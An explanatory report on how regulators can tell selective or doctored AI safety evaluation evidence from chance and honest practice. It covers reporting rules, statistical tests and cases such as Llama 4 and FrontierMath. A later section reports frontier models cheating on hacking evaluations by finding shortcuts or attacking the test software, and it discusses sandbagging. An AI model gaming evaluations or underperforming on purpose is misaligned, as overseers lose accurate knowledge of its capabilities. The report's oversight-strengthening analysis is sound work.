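# Detecting cherry-picked or doctored evaluation data in developer-submitted AI safety evidence

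## What developers submit and what a regulator can see

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, or will do it when given the chance. Developers of the most capable models run most of these tests themselves and report the results to regulators and the public. Since 2025, the European Union and several American states have required parts of this reporting by law. A developer's submission is the evaluation evidence it gives a regulator, which consists of scores and sometimes the test items and records behind them.

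The weakness of this arrangement is that the company that wants to sell the model also produces the evidence about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They add that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A developer could report only the results that suit it (selection), or change or invent data (alteration). Whether a regulator could notice depends first on how much of the test it can see.

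### One evaluation from start to finish

When a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer systems, a low score makes the model look safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and hold back the release or take other precautions if it succeeds. The procedure rests on the assumption that if evaluators cannot make the model do well on the proxies, it is probably safe to deploy, so a failed task counts as evidence of safety regardless of why the model failed.

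Staff begin by writing or collecting items, which are the individual tasks or questions in a test. Suppose they collect 400 items and keep 200 for the evaluation set. It is legitimate to drop an item because it is broken or duplicates another, but not because the model solved it. A regulator who receives a score on the 200 items can't see the discarded items or the reasons they were dropped.

A score also depends on the model version, which the model's name alone does not identify. During development a model exists as a series of snapshots, often alongside a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. The release version may decline a hacking task that the helpful-only version completes. Outside testers face the same problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested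 an early snapshot of an Anthropic model.

The developer also chooses the settings and tools, and therefore how much effort goes into drawing out the model's full ability (elicitation). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists choices that developers disclose, including flexible limits on the length of the model's work and "pass@5" results, which count an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each item on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it scores 20% with one attempt and 67% with five (1 − 0.8⁵). Both scores are accurate, but a regulator who sees only the 20% cannot tell whether the model is weak or the developer made little effort to draw out its ability.

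A person or program then scores the outputs. The score depends on how half-finished break-ins, crashed runs, and refusals of tasks the model could have done are counted. Counting all of these as failures lowers the capability score. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, commits them to giving evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower capability estimates.

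Averaging can also hide a high score on the most important items. Suppose the model solves 9 of the 180 routine items in the 200-item set and 12 of the other 20, which concern the step that matters most to a real attacker. Its overall score is 10.5%, but it scores 60% on those 20 items.

Last, the developer decides what goes in the report. It may have tried three versions with two sets of instructions each and reported only one of the six scores. Someone has to make all of these decisions, and most have several defensible answers, but a regulator who receives a single percentage doesn't see any of the decisions behind it.

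### Which direction is flattering

The hacking test is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Others of this kind test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or manipulate large numbers of people. Developers work hard to get high scores on ordinary product benchmarks, but on these evaluations a low score makes the model look better. A low score is also unusually easy to get, because the developer only has to withhold a tool or a second attempt.

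Under the EU Code, a low score can also help release a developer from the commitment to bring in independent external evaluators for a given risk. The release applies if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher than the reference model on a set of relevant lightweight benchmarks.

Refusal evaluations give a model harmful requests and measure how often it declines, so a higher score looks better. Many developers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines, where a lower score is better. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first test and a terrible one on the second, so a refusal rate reported alone is weak evidence of good judgement.

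A third kind concerns agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Evaluators place the agent in a simulated setting and record whether it exceeds its permissions, deceives its supervisors or cheats on the task. The score is usually a rate of bad behaviour, so a low score makes the model look safe. The scorer must decide which actions in a long record count as misconduct, which leaves more room for judgement than marking a multiple-choice answer. Even if the developer is honest, the model may recognise the test and behave better, or perform worse, than it otherwise would. The Code includes this in its definition of deception.

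### What developers must hand over, and to whom

Europe has the most demanding reporting rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail about what an evaluation report should contain. Most of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code. The Code's chairs call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and developers may show compliance in other ways. Signing the Code reduces their administrative burden, but its opening states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

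A developer that signs must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with descriptions of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and a comparison of scores across model versions and settings. On paper, these requirements cover most of the hidden decisions in the hacking example. The weakness is that the developer first judges which results are relevant.

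The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a "sufficiently large number" more if the AI Office asks. The developer draws these samples itself. Even if it draws them honestly, five samples from a refusal test in which the model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests will include at least one harmful answer only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

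Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results, ready for the AI Office for ten years after release. This does not explicitly require them to keep every output.

The Commission's powers under the Act itself back up the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began in August 2025, but that the powers covering information requests, access to models and recalls began only on 2 August 2026. Those powers are now available. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

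California requires much less. SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its fullest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes those duties. When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries about risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months. For a publicly released model, the state therefore routinely sees only the evaluation summary that the public sees.

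New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to publish summaries of assessments and results, and to send the internal-use summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services. These duties start on 1 January 2027. Registration is already open, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, but the registration statement covers ownership and contact details, not tests. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could later ask for underlying records without a new statute. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading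 statements about catastrophic risk.

Illinois instead requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state to do so. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework, which may or may not involve examining the test records.

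China's rules are more specific about the test. The technical standard TC260-003, issued in February 2024, has providers of generative AI services assess themselves, or hire someone to do it, using question banks the providers build. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third holds questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded TC260-003 in November 2025 and keeps the self-assessment. Random drawing protects against picking easy questions from the bank, but the bank itself may still be easy. Even a regulator who has every question in the bank cannot tell which questions the provider tried and discarded.

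The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brundage and colleagues counter that transparency alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Their argument is stronger for a regulator worried about doctored data. A published summary usefully commits the developer to a statement, but it gives the regulator very little to check that statement against.

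### Four levels of access

How much a regulator can check depends on which of four things it holds.

| Level of access | What the regulator has | What it can do | Where it gets this now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Percentages, item counts, perhaps margins of error | Check that the figures agree with each other | California; New York from 2027; EU Model Reports |
| Item-level records | Prompt, output, score, time and settings for each item in each run | Rescore outputs, recompute averages, look for copied or invented entries | EU: five samples per evaluation, more on request |
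| The whole pool of items | Every item the developer wrote or tried, including those it left out | Compare reported with unreported items, draw its own sample | No routine duty in the EU or the three states |
| The model itself | Working access to the version the developer tested | Repeat the test, or run a new one | The Commission, on request |

One level of access does not substitute for another. A regulator with access to the model but not the item-level records can run its own test, but if its score differs from the developer's, it cannot find out where the two runs diverged. If it has the item-level records but not the full pool of test items, it can verify every record and still miss the items the developer left out.

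Model access also varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often have limited access, information and time, and that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, rank access by how far it reaches into the model, from watching its outputs to inspecting its internal workings and beyond. They compare the access that each law's accepted evidence seems to assume with what independent testers can routinely get. By their coding, which they acknowledge involves judgement, structured access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's Article 55, while SB 53 presumes access that independent testers do not currently have. They also point out that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record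 as a model that never had one, so no check on test data can tell the two apart, even if the records are completely honest.

### Telling distortion from chance

Scores vary by chance, so a regulator needs a way to decide when a discrepancy is too large for chance to explain. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A regulator with access to the model tries 100 new requests of the same kind, and the model complies with 10. That is twice the reported failure rate, but only five more failures than that rate would predict.

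The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing is wrong, which here means that the model really fails on 5% of such requests, independently from one request to the next. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For 10 failures in 100 requests, the p-value is the probability of 10 or more failures, which is 2.8%.

Before looking at the results, the regulator should decide how small a p-value will prompt further questions. A common choice is 5%. In this example that means flagging the developer at 10 failures or more, because 9 or more would occur 6.3% of the time by luck alone. This rule has a 2.8% chance of raising a false alarm, meaning a flag against an honest developer.

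Power is the probability that the test detects a distortion of a given size if one exists. If the model's true failure rate is 10%, double the reported figure, the rule catches it 55% of the time. Power rises to 94% if the true rate is 15% and falls to 16% if it is 7%. Increasing the sample to 400 requests, with a flag at 29 failures, raises power against a true rate of 10% to about 98% while keeping the false-alarm rate near 3%. A regulator can therefore conclude little from a test that finds nothing until someone states its power. The EU Code lists measuring significance and power among the ways a developer can show that its own evaluations are sound.

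The p-value of 2.8% is calculated by assuming that the developer was honest, so it does not mean that the developer is 97.2% likely to have cheated. Harder requests from the regulator or a different model version could also produce a low p-value. A regulator that applies this rule to 40 honest evaluations should expect to wrongly flag about one, and has a 68% chance of flagging at least one.

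## Selection, alteration and the practices they are confused with

A discrepancy too large to be due to chance may come from misconduct or from several things that happen in honest laboratories, and a regulator has to look for different evidence of each.

### Two definitions

Selection means reporting only some of the items, benchmarks, runs or model versions that the developer tested, and choosing them because of their results. Every report leaves something out, so an omission alone is weak evidence of selection. A developer is selecting if it would have reported a different subset had the scores come out differently. Reporting whichever model version had the lowest hazard score (its score on a dangerous-capability test) is therefore selection, while always reporting the final version is not, even if that version happens to score lowest.

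A developer can select among tasks, benchmarks, runs or model snapshots. It can drop individual hacking tasks that the model solved, or run six hacking benchmarks and publish only the four with low scores. It can repeat one test three times and report only the run with the lowest score, or test several snapshots of the model and report only one. Scoring counts as part of a run, so a developer that scores the same outputs under three sets of rules and reports only the lowest figure is also selecting.

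Alteration means changing, inventing or copying items, labels, outputs or scores, so that the submission no longer matches what happened in the test. A label is any fixed information attached to a result, such as the correct answer, the category of harm or the name of the model version. A developer might soften a harmful request after the model has answered it, replace a harmful reply with a refusal, or mark a solved task as failed. It might also test 500 requests, duplicate the records and report 1,000, which keeps the same refusal rate but makes it look more precise than it is.

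Selection and alteration can produce almost the same score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 200 hacking tasks, or 20%. If the developer removes 24 of the solved tasks, it reports 16 out of 176, or 9.1%. If it keeps all 200 tasks but marks 22 of the solved ones as failures, it reports 18 out of 200, or 9%. A regulator could rescore all 176 records in the first submission without finding an error, because all of them are accurate, so it would need the 24 missing tasks to detect the removal. In the second submission, 22 records show a successful hack with a score of zero, so rescoring would expose the change unless the developer had also rewritten the outputs.

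### Practices that produce similar scores

Other practices can also leave a regulator with a misleading score, and several of them require no dishonesty.

| Practice | Do the records match what happened? | Usual effect on a hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of flattering results | Yes | Lowers it |
| Alteration to flatter the model | No | Lowers it |
| Test items in the training data | Yes | Raises it |
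| Weak elicitation | Yes | Lowers it |
| Honest removal of broken items | Yes | Either way |
| Cheating by the model | Yes, though a "solved" mark may be undeserved | Raises it |
| Underperformance by the model | Yes | Lowers it |

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe data contamination, which occurs when a developer trains a model on the same examples that later test it. The score then partly measures memory. They also describe a subtler version, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test. Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous on a hazard test, because the model solves tasks it could not have solved without that training. On a refusal test, it makes the model look safer. A model that met 500 harmful requests in training, each paired with a refusal, may refuse all 500 in the test but still answer a harmful request it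 has not seen before.

Removing items is often good practice, because benchmarks contain many errors. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Keeping such items makes scores weaker evidence. A developer removes items honestly when it decides which ones are broken without considering its model's results on them, and applies the same standard to every item.

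Weak elicitation differs from selection because the developer has no less flattering result to withhold. If it never gave the model tools or a second attempt, for example, it never obtained the higher hazard score that a developer practising selection has in its files.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The best-known disputes about selection concern Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard calculates scores from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for estimating strength from contests between pairs. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its arena score came from a different version than the one it released to the public.

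Meta denied wrongdoing, but Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes this remark and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

If LeCun is right, this was selection of model versions. Each score could be accurate, but anyone reading them under one name would credit a single model with the best abilities of several. If Meta had also stated that the released version produced all the scores, it would have mislabelled some of them, which is alteration. LeCun's position makes his account more credible, but he was leaving the company after serious disagreements and, by his own account, had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama. Branford and Kraft call the episode an "admitted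 manipulation", which overstates the evidence, because the admission came from someone outside the team and the company had denied wrongdoing.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated what companies did on the arena before their public scores appeared. They combined records of about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the arena's vision leaderboard brought its total to 43. The conference version describes one provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, which ranked second.

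The researchers attributed each anonymous model to an owner largely from its replies about its origins. They had more than a hundred such replies for some models, but only four, two and one for three of the variants they attributed to Meta. Models can also be wrong about their origins. LMArena's own experimental routing systems described themselves as ChatGPT, though the researchers listed those correctly. The count of 27 is therefore good evidence of extensive private testing, but it may not be exact.

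The researchers also could not see the private variants' scores. They showed that Meta had many unpublished results and that the arena's rules let a company choose among such results, but they could not show directly that Meta chose by score. A regulator with access only to a finished submission would have the same gap in its evidence.

To estimate how much a company could gain this way, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests several variants and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text and appendix. The second figure is safer to use because the appendix explains the simulation behind it.

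LMArena, which runs the arena, disputes that the gain is large. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily and that this spread determines the size of the simulated gain. LMArena's own analysis puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

The two sides disagree about luck by less than the gap between these numbers. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula in the paper's appendix gives a gain of about 18 points, not far from LMArena's 11. Most of the paper's larger figure comes from assuming that the variants differ in quality, so a company that tests many of them finds a better one. LMArena considers this a benefit of the service, which is a fair defence if the company then releases the variant it tested. A developer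 that tries ten versions of a safety filter and ships the best one has done something useful, even if luck makes the winning score slightly too high. The defence fails if the developer ships a different version, because users then get none of the improvement. The mismatch between Meta's arena version and its released version therefore matters more than the number of variants.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real arena. Without telling the organisers, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But this also supports the researchers' point, because a company that may publish the better of two scores gains from noise without improving its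 model, in this case by about 8 points over the pair's average. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins overlap as well, and two pairs are too few to measure the typical gain.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It nevertheless promised that, if more than ten models were tested in parallel before release, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. This is a sensible remedy, because those votes cannot have influenced the choice of which variant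 to release.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most rivals scored around 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch, the research organisation that built the benchmark, and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

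The safeguards were weak. Fortune (2025) quotes Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, as saying the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Besiroglu also described a set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, that would allow independent checks. But Epoch AI wrote that it was still finalising this set, so the set could not have been used to check the score announced in December.

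TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the released o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. If o3 solved 25% of 180 problems in one test and 10% of 290 in another, chance would produce a gap that wide far less than once in 10,000 comparisons. A regulator using the p-value rule would have flagged it.

The difference between OpenAI's and Epoch's results had several ordinary explanations. According to a news report reprinted by BusinessGhana, Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used stronger supporting software, given the model more computing time, or tested it on an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. ARC Prize, which tested o3 on a different benchmark, says OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's later result.

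Outsiders established that OpenAI had undisclosed financial ties to the test and access to most of its answers, but not that it trained on the problems or altered any results. Since OpenAI also published the lower figure, the 25% is weak evidence of selection, although the company chose which number to promote. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy evaluation. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but it shows only that contamination was possible.

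In the Llama 4, Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath cases, companies wanted high scores for capability, and rivals and independent testers had reasons and means to check them. On a hazard test, a lower score looks better, so the developer would have had reason to report o3's 10% and omit its 25%. The same innocent explanations would apply, but fewer people could test them, since developers seldom publish the items in their most sensitive tests.

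A developer's control over what outside testers publish can also make safety evidence selective. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its report. METR understood the review to concern only confidential information and made no changes to its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's account gives no reason to think OpenAI abused this right. A regulator that receives approved reports should still ask how many outside evaluations took place, because it cannot see reports that a developer blocked.

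### When the model itself distorts the test

A model can distort a safety evaluation without help from its developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this in July 2026, using tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI uses the word without implying that the model intends to deceive anyone.

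All five models attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs for each model.

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates include both successful and failed attempts. AISI treats them as minimums because it used another AI model to find the attempts, and that model may have missed some. AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge the published results contain no successful cheating. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was little use.

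How much cheating raises scores depends on the test and on how carefully someone looks for cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past records, and Hamin and Edelman, who work there, report that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and in at least 4.8% on another security benchmark. The Cybench figure represents very few cases, with three identified for GPT-5 and one for o3.

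Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks in *Every Model Cheats* and found far more cheating than CAISI did. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but this figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of all runs, including failures. Measured that way, cheated passes made up about 15% of his runs, still far above CAISI's figure. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. Strongly worded rules reduced cheating, but eight models still produced cheated passes under the strictest version.

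On a hazard test, this kind of cheating makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic reported a Cybench pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating. If some of those passes were undeserved, the published score overstated the model's cybersecurity skill.

The developer's opportunity comes afterwards, when someone has to decide how to count the cheated runs. METR faced this decision when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheated runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them reliable.

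Even good guidance does not settle how to score runs in which the model cheated. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators discard these runs when they are rare and might mark them as failures when they are common. Both treatments are reasonable, but on METR's data their results differ by a factor of six. METR's lowest figure, 11 hours, came from its standard method of counting cheating as failure, so it was not chosen to make the model look good. A developer that calculated all three figures and submitted only the 11 hours because it was the lowest would be selecting, even though every run was real and the scoring rule was defensible.

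A model could also lower a hazard score by holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously. More recent models give some reason for concern, as METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. If a model holds back without being told to, an honest developer may submit a flattering score without knowing it. A developer alters the evidence if it tells the model to fail and removes that instruction from the records.

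### Thirty items dropped after the scores were in

In the earlier example, the model solves 40 of 200 hacking tasks. After seeing the results, the developer drops 30 tasks as ambiguous. The model had solved 18 of them, so the new score is 22 out of 170, or 12.9%.

If ambiguity had nothing to do with success, the regulator would expect about 6 solved tasks among the 30. Eighteen is far too many to be chance, but there could be an honest reason. A badly built hacking task sometimes leaves the answer where the model can find it, and a model will solve such tasks more often than sound ones. The developer had seen the scores, but that is not conclusive either, because staff find many faults only when they read what the model did.

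A better check is to have reviewers who do not know the scores examine all 200 tasks. Suppose they agree that the 30 are ambiguous but find 60 more with the same fault, all of which the model failed. Removing all 90 leaves 22 solved out of 110, which is 20% again. Each of the developer's removals was justified, but the developer applied the standard mainly where that lowered the score. This is selection, and a regulator who examined only the 30 dropped tasks would find no fault with their removal.

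This can happen in an honest team. Staff who expect a weak model will investigate a surprising success but accept an expected failure. A security alert, set off by the model's attempts to cheat, was the only reason AISI discovered that one of its own hacking tasks had been impossible to solve. An impossible task always counts as a failure, which lowers the hazard score. A team that reviews only the tasks its model solved would never find such a task.

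If the reviewers instead agreed with the developer on the 30 tasks and found no others, the removal would be honest and 12.9% would be the better estimate. The developer should still report the 20% and list the dropped tasks, since a regulator who sees only the final figure has no reason to ask for the review.

### A low score obtained with little effort

The model described earlier scores 20% with one attempt at each task and 67% with five. Its developer allows one attempt and no special tools, and reports the 20%. Whether this is selection depends on what else the developer did.

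If a developer ran only the weak test and described the settings accurately, it neither selected nor altered anything. The score is true, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe. If the developer also ran the stronger test and left it out because of the score, it selected among runs. Even a small trial counts as a run, so a developer that tries 20 tasks with better tools, sees the model solve most of them and then orders the full test without the tools has chosen its method because of a result. If the developer ran the weak test but falsely recorded five attempts per task, it altered the record.

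The first three of these submissions could look identical from the outside. The regulator may not need to know which one it has before acting, because in every case it can ask for a higher-effort test or run one itself. It needs the developer's internal records only if it wants to show that the developer already knew the answer.

Evaluation results often differ because testers put in different amounts of effort, without any intent to mislead. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini performed worse at mathematics in the ordinary chat interface than its published scores had suggested. It suggests that OpenAI may have got more out of the model by using additional computing time, tools and repeated attempts. A developer that tested a dangerous capability through the ordinary chat interface would get a reassuring score without trying to mislead anyone. A regulator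 that mistook this for selection would search for hidden results that do not exist when it should be asking for a better test.

### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Neither definition requires the developer to have meant to mislead. Selection requires that the results influenced what the developer reported, which can happen even when developers believe they are cleaning up their data. Alteration requires that someone or something changed the record after the test, so a faulty script that copies 500 records twice has altered the submission.

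When a model cheats, CAISI similarly does not ask whether it understood that it was breaking the rules, because an unintended solution damages the measurement either way. The same reasoning applies to developers: the score in the example of the 30 tasks is equally wrong whether the staff were dishonest or careless, and a regulator that relies on it misjudges the model in the same way.

The definition also leaves out intent for a practical reason. Test records can show that a developer removed solved tasks at three times the expected rate, but they rarely show why. Branford and Kraft think widespread intentional misconduct in benchmarking is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. If the definition required intent, a regulator could have clear evidence of a distorted score and still be unable to name the problem or demand a correction.

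The word "alteration" sounds like an accusation, and it can seem unfair to use it both for a company whose script duplicated some files and for one that invented test results. A regulator can reduce this problem by describing exactly what changed and asking for an explanation before it says anything about blame. Intent matters a great deal when the regulator decides on a penalty, or on whether to trust the developer's other submissions. But the regulator first has to decide whether to rely on the score, and for that it needs to know only how the score was produced.

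## How far selection can move a result

Selection can make a safety measure that does nothing look effective. The number of results the developer has to choose from largely determines how easily this happens.

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse more harmful requests, but the training has no effect. The developer tests the model before and after on N benchmarks and calls an improvement significant if its p-value is at or below a threshold, written α. On any one benchmark, luck produces a significant improvement with probability α and fails to do so with probability 1 − α. If the benchmarks are independent, luck fails on all of them with probability (1 − α)^N. The chance that at least one worthless result looks significant is therefore

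1 − (1 − α)^N

For α = 0.05 and N = 20, this is 64%. It is 23% with 5 benchmarks and 92% with 50.

The formula overstates the risk when the tries are correlated. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so each extra variant adds less chance of a lucky high score than an independent try would. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) considered a company that privately tests 27 variants (the number Singh and colleagues counted for Meta on Chatbot Arena) and publishes the best. Depending on how correlated the variants' scores are, the published result has to clear the same threshold as the best of 5 to 19 independent tries.

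Benchmarks also overlap in what they measure. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, behave like roughly two separate measures. A developer choosing among those six therefore has fewer real differences to exploit. But each benchmark has its own items, so chance can still raise or lower each score separately.

### What luck is worth in points

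The easiest way to get a different result is to run the same test again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Across twelve set-ups, the gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gaps persisted at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model give the same output every time. One agent averaged 23.9%, with runs from 21.4% to 26.4%. If those tasks had measured a dangerous capability, the agent's developer could have reported only the 21.4% run, and the records for every task in it would have been accurate.

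Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall refusal rate, so a developer that chooses among whole runs gains less than that figure suggests. It would gain more by choosing the most favourable run for each prompt.

Reporting the best of several scores inflates a result more as the number of tries increases, but the inflation grows slowly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated two equally good systems whose developers try several configurations on the same items and report the highest score. Choosing among 3 configurations inflated the score by 1.5 points, and choosing among 50 inflated it by 4.0. When one developer tried 50 configurations and the other tried 3, the first came out ahead 94% of the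 time.

Selection can inflate a result without anyone cheating. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 benchmarks and estimated that ranking models by score overstates the top model's performance by 0.09 to 3.86 points, because the model in first place is usually there partly by luck. A regulator that retests a winning model and finds its score was 2 points too high has therefore learned little about the developer's honesty.

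### Why asking for more datasets does not help

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) shows that requiring results on many datasets, which is meant to average out luck, can make a false claim easier. In the paper's model, a reporter tests a new method on every available dataset and submits only the most favourable results. The measured improvement on each dataset is normally distributed around the true improvement, with a standard deviation of 1. In the worst case, the true improvement is zero.

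A reader who assumes that the reporter chose datasets at random will call the average improvement significant if it exceeds 1.645/√N_P, where N_P is the number of datasets in the report. This threshold falls as N_P grows, because the average of many random results should be close to the true improvement. But if the reporter submits only the best 40% of results, as in the table, their average stays high however many there are.

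| Datasets available | Datasets reported | Average needed for significance | Typical average of the reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The reporter has only a slightly better than even chance of supporting a false claim with ten datasets, but is almost certain to succeed with a hundred. Komiyama and Maehara prove that any share below half will work once there are enough datasets. Their proof requires about 2,400 reported datasets to guarantee success at a 40% share, but the table shows that far fewer are enough in practice.

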